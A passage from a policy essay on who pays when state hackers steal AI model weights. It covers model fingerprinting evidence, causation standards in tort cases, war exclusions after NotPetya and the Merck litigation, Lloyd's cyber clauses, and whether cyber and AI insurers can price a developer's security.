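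In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured how widely the numbers were spread in each of four sets of weights that control how a model relates the words in a text to one another. They did this for every layer, giving each model four curves running from its first layer to its last. They then calculated how closely the two models' curves matched, with 1 being a perfect match. The four scores were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

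They also checked models whose ancestry is public. Nvidia made one of its Nemotron models by training Meta's Llama 3.1 further, and the two models' curves were almost identical. Qwen's developers had converted a small model into a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model is used for each word and which Pangu also has. The curves stayed similar through that conversion.

Huawei denied that it had built Pangu by training another company's model further. No court or neutral examiner appears to have settled the matter.

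The average score is suspiciously high, but Huawei's lawyers could challenge it on several grounds. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, some of them related. Even if no unrelated pair scored as high as Pangu and Qwen, the true rate of false matches could still be 4% or more. Standard significance tests do not help much, because they measure whether two curves are more alike than random ones. For a model with 48 layers, a score of 0.5 would pass such a test easily, and Yoon and colleagues found similar scores between models nobody accuses of copying. Pangu also splits text into tokens differently from Qwen, which the accusers could explain only by guessing how Huawei had adapted the model.

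The second test from Zhu and colleagues would probably be better evidence, because it works on models with different designs and they checked it on 141 pairs of unrelated models. Experts have argued this much over two models that anyone can download, and they would have far more to dispute if one of the models were on a foreign intelligence agency's servers.

### When a free model could have done the same damage

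Even if the hospital proved that a state held a stolen copy, it would still have to connect that copy to the attack. The tests all require either the model's weights or the ability to send it prompts. A hospital usually has only the malicious code and its own computer logs, and several models might have written the same code. The developer might have a record of requests made through its online service, but not of requests to a stolen copy running on the attacker's own machines.

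The hospital would then face the argument that a freely available model would have done just as well. Suppose an expert reconstructs the attack and runs it many times with each model. The stolen model succeeds in 60% of attempts and the best free one in 40%. Of every 60 attacks that succeed with the stolen model, about 40 would have succeeded with the free one, so there is a one in three chance that the attack would have failed without the theft. If the free model succeeds in only 20% of attempts, that chance rises to two in three, and the hospital has enough evidence to take the case to a jury.

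The hospital therefore must show that the stolen model more than doubled the chance of success. Courts have used the same threshold for drugs. The Ninth Circuit, applying California law when *Daubert* returned to it in 1995, required proof that a morning sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

This standard will be hardest to meet where free models are nearly as good as the stolen one, and distillation helps them catch up. One blogger considers Z.AI's free model, GLM 5.3, as capable as Mythos 5. The US agencies accuse Z.AI of training on billions of tokens from American models.

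*Zuchowicz* offers a way around part of the problem. A naval hospital told Patricia Zuchowicz to take a drug at twice the maximum recommended dose, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Nobody could rule out that the normal dose would have caused it too. The Second Circuit still upheld an award for her family, because doses are limited to prevent harmful side effects. It reasoned that in such cases the careless party should have to produce evidence that its carelessness made no difference.

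In a weight theft case, the free model is like the normal dose and the stolen one is like the overdose. A judge who followed *Zuchowicz* could let a jury decide without exact success rates, and leave it to the developer to show that a free model would have been enough. But the decision would not help a hospital that could not show that the attacker had used the stolen model, because everyone knew that Zuchowicz had taken the pills. The decision also applied Connecticut law, which California's judges need not follow.

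In the running example, the developer expected to pay for 12% of the harm to outsiders, assuming that victims could always prove where the harm came from. If they can prove it only half the time, the developer's expected share drops to 6%. If courts also compensated lost profits, the 12% would rise to 24%, but victims would still have to prove the source of the harm five times in six for the developer's share to reach the 20% that justifies the security spending.

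### The incentive not to keep evidence

Much of the evidence that victims need will exist only if the developer creates it. The developer chooses how closely to log access to the weights, whether to plant a fingerprint and whether to investigate an unusual transfer of data. The threat of lawsuits gives it a reason to do little of this. Ramakrishnan finds this incentive especially worrying because society depends largely on the same companies to discover what their models can do. He therefore considers liability alone inadequate and in some respects perverse.

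The effect could be fairly large in the running example. Suppose victims can prove their case after one theft in ten if the developer keeps poor records, and after six in ten if it keeps detailed logs and plants a fingerprint. With the security spending in place, the yearly chance of theft is 4%, and the developer pays $2.4 billion (12% of $20 billion) if victims prove their case. The logs and fingerprint then add $48 million a year to its expected liability (0.04 × 0.5 × $2.4 billion). A purely self-interested developer would use them only if they saved it more than $48 million a year plus their running costs.

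Developers might well keep logs, because logs also help to catch a thief before the copying is finished. Under negligence, a careful developer needs records to prove its care, whereas under strict liability care is no defence. Negligence therefore gives developers some extra reason to preserve evidence, but only if their records would look good to a jury.

Ramakrishnan concludes that the government, or outside experts whom both sides can trust, should make sure that developers investigate their risks properly. For stolen weights, a rule to this effect could be narrower than a full security mandate. It could require developers to keep access logs and deposit a model fingerprint with a neutral body, but let them choose their own defences. The people writing the rule would need to know what a useful log contains, but they could write it without knowing how to stop a foreign intelligence agency.

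Judges could do something similar without a new law. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required. Nobody saw what happened. The Supreme Court of California reasoned that a lifeguard would also have been a witness, so it made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths. A court could make a developer without proper logs prove that its weak security had not enabled the theft. But the hospital would first have to prove the theft without the logs, which might have been the best evidence of it.

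## NotPetya: insurers, war exclusions and attacks by states

People harmed with a stolen model might win a lawsuit against the developer without identifying the thief, but the developer's insurer may refuse to pay if the thief was a state. Commercial policies usually exclude losses from war, and newer versions of this war exclusion also exclude some cyberattacks by states. Insurers rewrote the exclusion around the time they were losing the main lawsuit over NotPetya, a 2017 Russian cyberattack that cost companies around the world billions of dollars.

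### How NotPetya spread

By April 2017, hackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that businesses in Ukraine use to send tax data to the government. They hid a back door in the program's updates. On 27 June, the NotPetya malware spread through that back door, encrypting files and showing a ransom demand.

The drug maker Merck had a server in Ukraine that ran the program. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and eventually more than 40,000, according to the decision in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2023). NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil company Rosneft.

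CyberScoop reported estimates of NotPetya's worldwide cost as high as $10 billion. Merck put its loss at about $1.4 billion, and the food company Mondelez lost $188 million, according to Tech2Geek's *The Untold Story of NotPetya*. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million. But the security firm ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018).

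Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack. The White House called the attack part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilise Ukraine. In October 2020 a grand jury indicted six Russian military intelligence officers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020).

### Merck's insurers refuse to pay

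Merck had 26 property policies, which together would pay up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. They covered all risks of physical loss or damage, including corruption of data and software, except those specifically excluded. One exclusion was for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, a military force or their agents.

Merck sued in August 2018, and most of the insurers formally refused to pay later that month. Their consultant had concluded that hackers working for Russia were very likely responsible. Merck disputed this, but the trial judge did not need to settle it because he held that the exclusion would not apply even if Russia was behind the attack. The appeals court dates his order to December 2021, while Carrier Management (2023) dates the decision to January 2022.

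The rules for reading insurance policies greatly helped Merck. A policyholder must show that its loss falls within the basic terms of the policy, and the insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies. Courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour.

The insurers argued that "hostile" covers anything a government does out of ill will or a desire to harm. In May 2023 the appeals court held instead that the exclusion requires military action. It found that courts had applied such clauses only to a clear war or concerted military action. Courts had applied them to a passenger's death on the Lusitania, which a German submarine sank, and to a milk plant near Saigon that caught fire when a military flare drifted over it, but had refused to apply them to an airliner that hijackers destroyed. The trial judge had also pointed out that insurers knew about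 cyberattacks by states but had kept almost the same wording for years.

The law firm Kennedys argued in *What is Hostile or Warlike?* that the trial ruling was wrong because the judge limited the clause to "traditional" warfare, a word it does not contain, and ignored the meaning of "hostile". The criticism has some force. The appeals judges described NotPetya as wholly outside any armed conflict, although Russian-backed forces had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014 and the White House had linked the attack to that conflict. But the insurers wrote the clause and could easily have mentioned cyberattacks, so they had a weak case for asking the court to read it broadly. Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026) suggests that an English court might well decide such a case differently.

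Many insurers had settled by the time of the appeal. The remaining eight, with about $699 million in dispute, settled in January 2024 before New Jersey's highest court could rule. In a similar dispute, Mondelez sued its insurer, Zurich, in Illinois in 2018 for $100 million. Zurich also relied on an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. The two companies settled during the trial in October 2022, so the court did not rule on what the exclusion meant.

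An AI developer whose policy still has the old exclusion could rely on the Merck decision, since copying a file is even less like a military attack than NotPetya was. The rest of the policy might be a bigger problem, because Merck's policies covered the destruction, distortion or corruption of data, and a thief who copies weights leaves the originals intact.

### The new clauses

Much of the rewriting took place at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace in which many insurers sell cover under common rules. In November 2021 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents those insurers, published four model clauses for cyber policies. In August 2022 Lloyd's announced that, from 31 March 2023, standalone cyber policies would have to exclude state cyberattacks, as Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) explains. Insurers did not have to use the model clauses, but they had to exclude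 at least war and any state cyberattack that significantly impairs a country's security or ability to function.

The association revised its clauses in January 2023. The clauses differ from one another in how they treat attacks outside a war, especially attacks with a "major detrimental impact" on a country. The impact can be on the country's security or defence, or on its functioning if the attack disrupts an essential service such as banking, health care or electricity.

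| Model clause | State cyberattack as part of a war | Attack with a major impact on a country, policyholder's computers there | Same attack, policyholder's computers elsewhere | Any other state cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| No. 2 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Covered up to a lower limit |
| No. 3 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Covered |
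| No. 4 | Excluded | Excluded | Covered | Covered |

"Covered" here means only that the clause does not stop the insurer from paying. Some other term of the policy still might.

The association's 2021 *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* defined a cyber operation as a state's use of a computer to disrupt, deny, degrade, manipulate or destroy information. This definition did not cover a spy who only copied the weights. In 2023, the association added copying to the definition in its revised *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* and *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*. A developer with clause No. 1 in its policy therefore has no cover for a theft by state hackers.

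Lloyd's tightened its rules again in 2024. Some insurers had been using clauses that still covered wartime cyberattacks on computers outside the warring countries. Lloyd's banned these clauses from January 2025, although insurers may still sell such cover separately (Turk, 2024, *State backed cyber attack wordings*).

Under clause No. 4, Ukraine would probably count as a country that had suffered a major impact from NotPetya, but Merck's computers elsewhere would still be covered. That exception does not apply to attacks carried out as part of a war, so if the insurers could prove that NotPetya was part of the fighting in Ukraine, they would owe Merck nothing. The White House statement would be good evidence for them.

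According to Simmons & Simmons, many cyber policies outside Lloyd's still use wording close to a clause from before the Second World War. Two developers could therefore lose their weights to the same hackers and get different coverage decisions from their insurers.

### Deciding that a state was responsible

An insurer can use these clauses only if it can show that a state was behind the attack. The 2021 version gave most weight to the view of the government of the country where the affected computer was located. While that government was deciding, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference that a state was responsible, and it did not have to pay. If the government took unreasonably long, stayed silent or said it could not tell, the insurer had to prove its case with other evidence.

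The 2023 version drops the suspension of payments and doesn't give any government's view the most weight. The insurer and the policyholder consider any reasonable evidence they have, which may include an official statement, and the insurer still has the burden of proof. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) is closer to the older approach. It lets the insurer rely on a reasonable inference at first but requires proof if the affected country's government says nothing for too long.

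Governments may also disagree about who was responsible. Suppose hackers copy an American developer's weights from a data centre in the Gulf. The US government blames China, but the host government says it has seen no evidence. Under the 2021 clause, the host government's view would matter most but would not be decisive. Under the 2023 clause, a judge would consider both statements along with the other evidence. An insurer that had only the US government's statement, based on secret sources, would face some of the same difficulties as a hospital trying to prove who took the weights.

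Two sets of attacks in 2026 show that policyholders may have to wait for an official answer:

- In October, hackers took over refrigeration systems in hundreds of French supermarkets and heated the fridges to about 50°C, according to Hinton (2026), in *Many Hacked Supermarket Fridges Had Reached End Of Life, Danfoss Says*. France blamed Iran within a month, as Snape (2026) reported in *France blames Iran for fridge hacks as brokers confront cyber-physical exposures*.
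- Hackers attacked water systems in at least seven US states in the summer. Investigators suspected Iran but had not confirmed it by early August, according to Snape (2026), in *Water utility attacks revive cyber insurance's war exclusion debate*.

In August, US prosecutors announced a new indictment against 17 members of an Iranian hacking group that had broken into 144 American universities and at least 42 companies, in a campaign that ran until at least December 2017. Rosanes (2026) argues in *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus* that insurers would probably have to pay for similar attacks today, because break-ins at companies seldom have a major impact on a country. He describes clause No. 4 as the most widely used at Lloyd's. That should reassure an AI developer worried about an ordinary theft in peacetime.

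But American and Israeli forces struck Iran in February 2026, and an insurer could argue that a later Iranian attack on an American company was part of a war. If that argument succeeded, the clause would exclude the loss however small the damage. One analyst told Snape that the attacks on water systems were probably retaliation for the fighting, which an insurer would want to prove. If China stole an American model just before invading Taiwan, the insurer could argue that the theft was part of the "immediate preparation" for a war, which the 2023 clause also excludes.

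Some attacks fall into gaps between policies. Rosanes (2026) reported in *Iran probed over cyberattacks on 50 ships, raising coverage gap questions* that in November investigators were examining whether Iran was behind the attacks, which raised questions about gaps between marine, cyber and war cover. No court appears to have ruled on the new cyber clauses yet, and Simmons & Simmons expect disputes over how severe an impact must be and how long it must last.

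### A stolen model under clause No. 4

Suppose Chinese state hackers copy a developer's weights from an American data centre in peacetime, and the developer's cyber policy contains the 2023 version of clause No. 4. The developer might claim for its own loss from the theft, and later for what it owes people China harms with the model.

In the running example, the developer's own loss is $1 billion. Copying the weights is a cyber operation, but the clause excludes the loss only if the theft had a major impact on American security or defence. The developer's claim therefore gets weaker as the model gets more dangerous. Stealing a mediocre model would not have that impact, but if the model could break into power grids, the insurer could quote the developer's own warnings about what would happen if a rival state obtained it.

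Where the stolen copy was stored could also decide the claim. Even if the theft seriously damaged American security, the insurer could still pay under clause No. 4 for a copy taken from a data centre abroad, because that computer was outside the affected country. This gives developers a small but unwelcome reason to keep copies overseas. Either way, much of the $1 billion would probably go unpaid, because cyber policies usually cover the cost of investigating a breach and restoring systems but not the lost value of a trade secret.

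The clause also applies to the developer's liability to others, which is the larger amount. If China used the model to shut down one hospital, the insurer would probably have to cover the hospital's claim, because the shutdown would not have a major impact on the country. If China shut down hospitals across several states, the insurer could refuse to cover any of the resulting claims. The exception for computers elsewhere would not restore coverage, even for a claim from a hospital in Canada, because it applies only to computers that the developer or its suppliers use.

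The case is less clear if China passes the model to a criminal group that causes the blackout on its own initiative. The group's attack is not a state operation, but the theft was, and the insurer could argue that the developer's liability still arises from the theft. The developer would reply that the theft only copied a file and that the criminals' later choices caused the damage. It might also be using this argument in court against the victims, to show that the harm was too remote from its own carelessness.

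Some of the developer's arguments against the victims could weaken its insurance claim. It would want to prove that a top intelligence agency took the weights and that no reasonable precaution would have stopped it. The same evidence would help the insurer prove that a state was responsible. Suggesting that ordinary criminals might have done it would improve the developer's chance of keeping its insurance, but would make it harder to convince a jury that its security was adequate. A developer with a lot of insurance might therefore prefer to settle before anyone establishes who stole the weights.

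Cyber policies usually exclude deaths and injuries, and the general liability policies that normally cover them often exclude cyber incidents. The family of someone who died in a hospital blackout might therefore have a good claim against a developer that has no insurance for it, whether or not the attacker was a state.

### Many losses at once

Insurers worry about attacks by states mainly because a single attack could produce thousands of claims, which they call accumulation. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million. It expects ten claims a year, totaling $100 million. If the losses are independent, it should get more than 20 claims in a year less than once every 500 years, so it can cover its claims with a few hundred million dollars.

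Now suppose that all the customers use the same software and the only danger is one piece of malware that would hit them all at once. Each customer still has a 1% chance of a loss, and the insurer still expects to pay $100 million a year on average. But it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. It would have to keep that much money available or go bankrupt when the malware struck.

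Merck's losses alone involved 26 policies, and NotPetya hit many other companies on the same day. Turk explains that Lloyd's sees state attacks as a particular danger because a state may be trying to make another country's systems fail. According to a Swiss Re study described by Hinton (2026) in *Swiss Re*, private insurers cannot carry the most extreme accumulation of cyber losses.

That is a good reason to limit what insurers owe, but basing the limit on the attacker's identity is crude. Turk acknowledges that not every state attack threatens the whole market, and that widespread losses can have other causes. The CrowdStrike outage, for instance, involved no attacker. A cap on the insurer's total payout would deal with accumulation more directly, and nobody would need to find out who was responsible.

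A stolen AI model could cause a worse kind of accumulation. A state could use it against thousands of companies in the same week, and the insurers that covered the developer's liability might also cover many of the victims' losses. The victims' policies would probably contain similar exclusions. A hospital whose insurer refused to pay would have more reason to sue the developer, and the developer's insurer could then refuse to pay under its own exclusion.

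Clause No. 4 would leave most incidents covered but exclude most of the expected loss that insurance was supposed to price. In the running example, the average theft costs outsiders $20 billion. Suppose that nine thefts in ten lead to scattered attacks costing $2 billion, and one in ten leads to an attack that cripples the country and costs $182 billion. The average is still $20 billion, but the clause leaves the insurer responsible for only $1.8 billion of it, or 9%.

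If courts made the developer pay for all the harm, its $300 million of extra security would then cut the premium by only $108 million a year, instead of $1.2 billion. Even with the $60 million the developer would save on its own losses, that is too little to justify the spending.

The developer would still owe the excluded claims itself, which gives it another reason to spend on security, but only up to the amount it could pay. The spending cuts the yearly chance of a crippling attack from 1% to 0.4%, so this reason would make up the missing $132 million only if the developer had at least $22 billion to lose. A company with less to lose would do better financially to skip the spending and risk bankruptcy. Whatever the developer's size, its insurer would have little financial reason to check whether its defences could prevent the worst attacks.

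Some insurers have started to sell separate cover for attacks that war exclusions leave out. In April 2026 Canopius launched a policy for state cyberattacks that are part of a war or cause widespread disruption across a country. In July another Lloyd's insurer, Antares, backed a similar policy for American utilities, with caps on payments to each customer and in total (Musselwhite, 2026, *Antares backs affirmative cyber war cover for US essential-services providers*). The policy's wording is also meant to reduce the chance of disputes over who carried out an attack.

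These policies suggest that insurers will take on some of the risk if they can cap it, but the caps are tiny compared with the losses a stolen model could cause. Canopius' *Cyber War Insurance* offers up to $10 million per customer, which is 0.05% of the $20 billion in the running example. Unless a government agreed to pay, the developer and its victims would bear almost all of the rest.

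## Cyber insurance: whether insurers can price and improve a developer's security

An insurer can reward a developer for better security only if it can tell good security from bad. Insurers have covered attacks on computers since the late 1990s, and their record of judging ordinary companies' security is mostly discouraging. Some researchers think that insurers improved once ransomware made their mistakes expensive.

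### How an insurer sets the premium

Cyber insurance pays for losses when a company's computers are attacked or malfunction. It can cover both the company's own losses and other people's claims against the company, according to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The insurer usually begins with a questionnaire. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) lists typical questions, such as whether the company encrypts its data, updates its software regularly and asks for a second proof of identity at login. Many insurers also scan the parts of the company's network that are visible from the internet. A scan can find an out-of-date server, but not an employee who could walk out with a copy of a file. The insurer may refuse to sell a policy until the company adopts certain security controls.

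The insurer then sets the retention, which is how much of each loss the company pays before the insurer pays anything, and the limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. The premium depends on both.

Suppose an ordinary software company has a 5% chance each year of a breach that would cost $4.5 million. Its policy has a retention of $500,000 and a limit of $10 million, so the insurer would pay $4 million. The insurer expects to pay $200,000 a year, adds $100,000 for its own costs and profit, and charges $300,000. If better login checks and backups cut the chance of a breach to 3%, the expected payment falls to $120,000 and the premium to $220,000. The company saves $80,000 a year in premium and, on average, another $10,000 on its own share of the losses, so it gains by spending $60,000 a year on those controls.

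A discount of this size would not encourage a developer to protect itself against states. Even if the company could cut its chance of a breach to zero, its premium would fall by only $200,000, while the AI developer's extra security in the running example costs $300 million a year.

### What underwriters learn about security

In 2001 the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that insurance discounts would strongly influence which systems companies chose. Researchers have since looked for that effect and found little of it.

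*Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, examined how American insurers write and price their policies, using documents the insurers had filed with regulators. Many insurers charged a flat rate, according to the study's abstract, which Schneier (2017) reproduces in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*. Others adjusted the rate for revenue and industry, and the more sophisticated ones also considered the customer's security controls. Woods and Moore's *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* reports that the study covered 235 filings and that 45% of the pricing formulas ignored security. The application forms asked for only rudimentary information about the customer's technical systems.

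Woods and Moore also interviewed nine underwriters at Lloyd's of London, who decide whether to insure a customer and at what price. Instead of filling in the form, large customers often had their brokers arrange a call on which several underwriters asked about security. Some questions went unanswered. One underwriter said that a company could buy cover without naming the suppliers it depended on. For an AI developer, those suppliers could include a cloud provider that holds a copy of the weights.

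The discounts were also small. One underwriter said that keeping good logs would earn a customer well under 10% off. Woods and Moore found that most controls cost far more than they save in premiums, and compared offering these discounts to cinemas trying to promote higher education by selling cheap tickets to students.

Insurers seldom make payment depend on a company maintaining good security after it buys a policy. Woods and Moore describe one exception, in which Columbia Casualty refused to pay Cottage Health System because Cottage had left factory settings unchanged and was using software too old to update, despite saying otherwise on its application. If a developer exaggerated its security to get a lower premium, its insurer could also refuse to pay after a theft, and victims would lose a source of payment because of a false statement they had never seen.

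Nine interviews are a small sample, and the research is several years old. But the underwriters had no obvious reason to play down their own influence, and the filings support what they said.

All nine agreed that insurers reduce losses after an attack by providing lawyers, investigators and other specialists. A study of 70 claims, which Woods and Moore cite, found that lawyers were among the most common costs. The specialists' help is valuable to a company that has leaked its customers' records, but it does much less for people harmed with a stolen model, because no specialist can retrieve the thief's copy.

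### Moral hazard and competition

Insurance makes a developer safer only if the insurer's pressure outweighs moral hazard, the carelessness that insurance can encourage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses this comparison to judge whether insurance reduces harm. An insurer can counter moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the customer, adjusting the premium to the risk, inspecting the customer's systems, requiring precautions and refusing claims from customers that broke the policy's terms.

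Moral hazard grows with the amount of cover. In the running example, a developer that expects to owe outsiders $4 billion after a theft saves exactly $300 million a year by spending $300 million on security. If it insured the whole $4 billion at a premium that ignored its security, the spending would save it only $60 million, all from its own losses, and it would stop spending. If the policy instead had a limit of $300 million, the spending would still save it $282 million. That is a small reduction in incentive, but it is enough to change the decision here because the spending only broke even without insurance.

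Trout summarises the case of critics who think that insurers often fail to push back. These critics point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate with one another, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information to avoid liability.

Competition helps explain why this happened in cyber insurance. Brokers earn a percentage of the premium, so they make more from broad cover with few conditions than from a cheaper policy with strict ones. Woods and Moore report that brokers steer applicants to the insurers that ask the fewest questions. An insurer that sends engineers to inspect a customer's network has to pay them, and may then lose the customer to a rival that only required a phone call.

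Payment card companies avoided this problem by agreeing on one security standard for shops that take cards. Woods and Moore think insurers who did the same would probably break competition law. The card standard has also not worked very well, since investigators of nearly every well-known theft of card data found that the breached company had not been complying with it.

Insurers have done better with other risks. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. The association's model codes became law in much of the United States, and car insurers later paid for crash tests that changed how manufacturers design cars. But fires and car crashes happen constantly, and an inspector can see whether a building has sprinklers.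 Hackers, unlike fires, also look for ways around the protections.

### What changed with ransomware

The strongest evidence that cyber insurers can learn comes from ransomware. Claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, surprising insurers, and Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers responded with large price increases. Woods's *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* argues that this episode ended about two decades in which the market had rewarded ignorance. Customers and brokers had looked for the lowest standards and prices, so insurers that understood security could not use their knowledge. After the losses, there was room for insurers that could price the risk accurately and push customers towards better security.

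Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness with making it standard to require more than a password to log in (multi-factor authentication). The article gives no figures, and companies had other reasons to adopt the precaution, including cyberattacks themselves.

Schwarcz and Wolff are unconvinced that insurers can price or improve a developer's security. In their account, most insurers still base premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so customers learn that better security won't save them money. Insurers' questionnaires also miss important details, such as whether a company that uses multi-factor authentication has forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Schwarcz and Wolff think only rules imposed before harm occurs are likely to substantially change how AI companies protect their systems.

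Woods may be right about where the market was heading, and Schwarcz and Wolff about how far it had got. Ransomware affected insurers because attacks were frequent enough to reveal which customers were vulnerable, victims reported them to get paid, and the insurers bore the losses. Weight theft by a state, by contrast, is rare, may never be discovered, and is often excluded from coverage.

Even after an attack, insurers may learn less than they could. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that insurers sometimes avoid collecting details about an incident because the people suing the customer might obtain them. A developer's insurer would have the same reason not to ask exactly how a thief got in, although the answer would help it price every other developer's policy.

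### Excluding AI from ordinary policies

Most business policies do not mention AI, so it is unclear whether they cover harm involving it. Insurers call this "silent" cover and are now trying to remove it. A subsidiary of the data company Verisk writes standard wording that many American insurers use. Its exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies took effect on 1 January 2026, and in July it confirmed that it was drafting one for AI agents, systems that act on their own. CSIS cites an April report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI.

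Some of these exclusions are very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed one that would rule out claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a hospital sued a developer with this clause over an attack that used a stolen model, the insurer would argue that the claim was about the use of AI. The developer could reply that the clause was meant for its own use of AI, not a thief's. Insurers also don't always use the exclusions that regulators approve. AIG obtained permission for one but said it had no current plans to apply it.

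A few specialists are selling the cover that other insurers are removing. An employee of one, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), describes a market "frothing with start-ups" in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. According to CSIS, AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover per customer, and Armilla, which sells policies on behalf of Lloyd's insurers, offers up to $25 million. Munich Re and the customer agree on an accuracy level for an AI system, and Munich Re pays if the system falls below it.

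The specialists do inspect what they insure, to some extent. AIUC certifies AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, which deals with problems such as leaked data and harmful outputs. That is more than many cyber insurers have done, but a company could meet such a standard with an agent built on a model whose weights were poorly guarded elsewhere. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that insurance can do for AI what it did for fire safety in Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC and Trout works for it, so all three have a commercial interest in that conclusion.

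No insurer appears to have announced a policy that expressly covers harm to outsiders from stolen weights. If a hospital were attacked with a stolen model and sued the developer, the developer would have to look for cover in policies written for other risks.

| Policy | What it usually covers | Why it might not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Investigating a breach, restoring systems and claims over leaked personal data | It usually excludes injuries and damaged property |
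| General liability | Injuries and damaged property | It often excludes cyber incidents, and increasingly AI |
| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' financial losses from a faulty service | The hospital may not be a customer, and the developer's service did not fail |
| Specialist AI | Wrong answers, poor performance and some breaches of regulations | The stolen model did what the thief wanted |

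The developer might still win a claim under a policy whose exclusions are unclear, as Merck did after NotPetya. But an insurer that did not know it was covering weight theft could not have adjusted the premium for the developer's weight security, so the policy would compensate victims without improving that security.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have

Neither company appears to have published the terms of its insurance. According to CSIS, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. Kevin Kalinich, an Aon executive, said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models.

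If all of that $300 million were available after a weight theft, it would cover 1.5% of the $20 billion of harm to outsiders in the running example. Cutting the chance of theft from 10% to 4% would reduce the insurer's expected payment by $18 million a year. Even if the insurer could see the improvement and passed on the whole saving, the developer would get very little towards a $300 million security programme.

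On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). Anthropic adds that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026).

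Companies list many risks in these filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence. But Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover one loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The settlement is less than a tenth of the harm to outsiders in the running example.

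Insurers could probably provide more cover than OpenAI reportedly has. Trout estimates that the largest companies can get at most about $20 billion of cover by combining several policies, and uses this as a rough limit on what private insurers can bear. Nobody has offered an AI developer close to that much.

Anthropic may not need an insurer to pay a $20 billion bill. In 2025 Trout thought a sudden liability of that size would probably bankrupt most AI start-ups, with Anthropic as a possible exception. By October 2026 Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), though it also had commitments of about $800 billion for computing power, which would take much of that money. Still, a company this rich would feel the threat of a $20 billion judgment directly. An insurer could add an outside check on Anthropic's security.

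OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered captive insurance, in which a company owns and funds its own insurer. This creates little moral hazard, because the company is still risking its own money. But it would not provide an independent check on the company's security, since the insurer's inspectors would ultimately work for the company they were inspecting. Captive insurance would lead to an independent inspection only if the captive passed part of the risk to outside insurers and they insisted on inspecting the company themselves.

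### Whether an insurer could tell SL3 from SL4

Suppose that a developer at SL3 has a 10% chance each year of losing its weights to a state, and that moving to SL4 would cut this to 4% for $300 million a year. An insurer should charge the SL4 developer less, but it would struggle to learn those percentages from past claims. It would need about 280 developer-years of records at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With five developers at each level, collecting those records would take 56 years. It would take longer if some thefts went undiscovered, and the figures would be out of date long before the insurer had enough records.

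CSIS notes that AI as a whole has a similar problem. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, found that generative AI fails three of Berliner's nine criteria for an insurable risk outright. False statements by AI systems alone have led to losses and claims ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot, to $110 million, in a defamation claim against Google.

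Without a useful record of claims, the insurer would have to test the developer's defences. A questionnaire might show that two people must approve access to the weights, but not whether a single administrator could bypass the rule. The insurer would need to examine the network, the suppliers and the staff checks, and then hire skilled attackers to try to steal a harmless file stored the same way as the weights. Governments would also have to share some of what they know about state hackers' methods, since an ordinary testing firm might not be able to imitate them.

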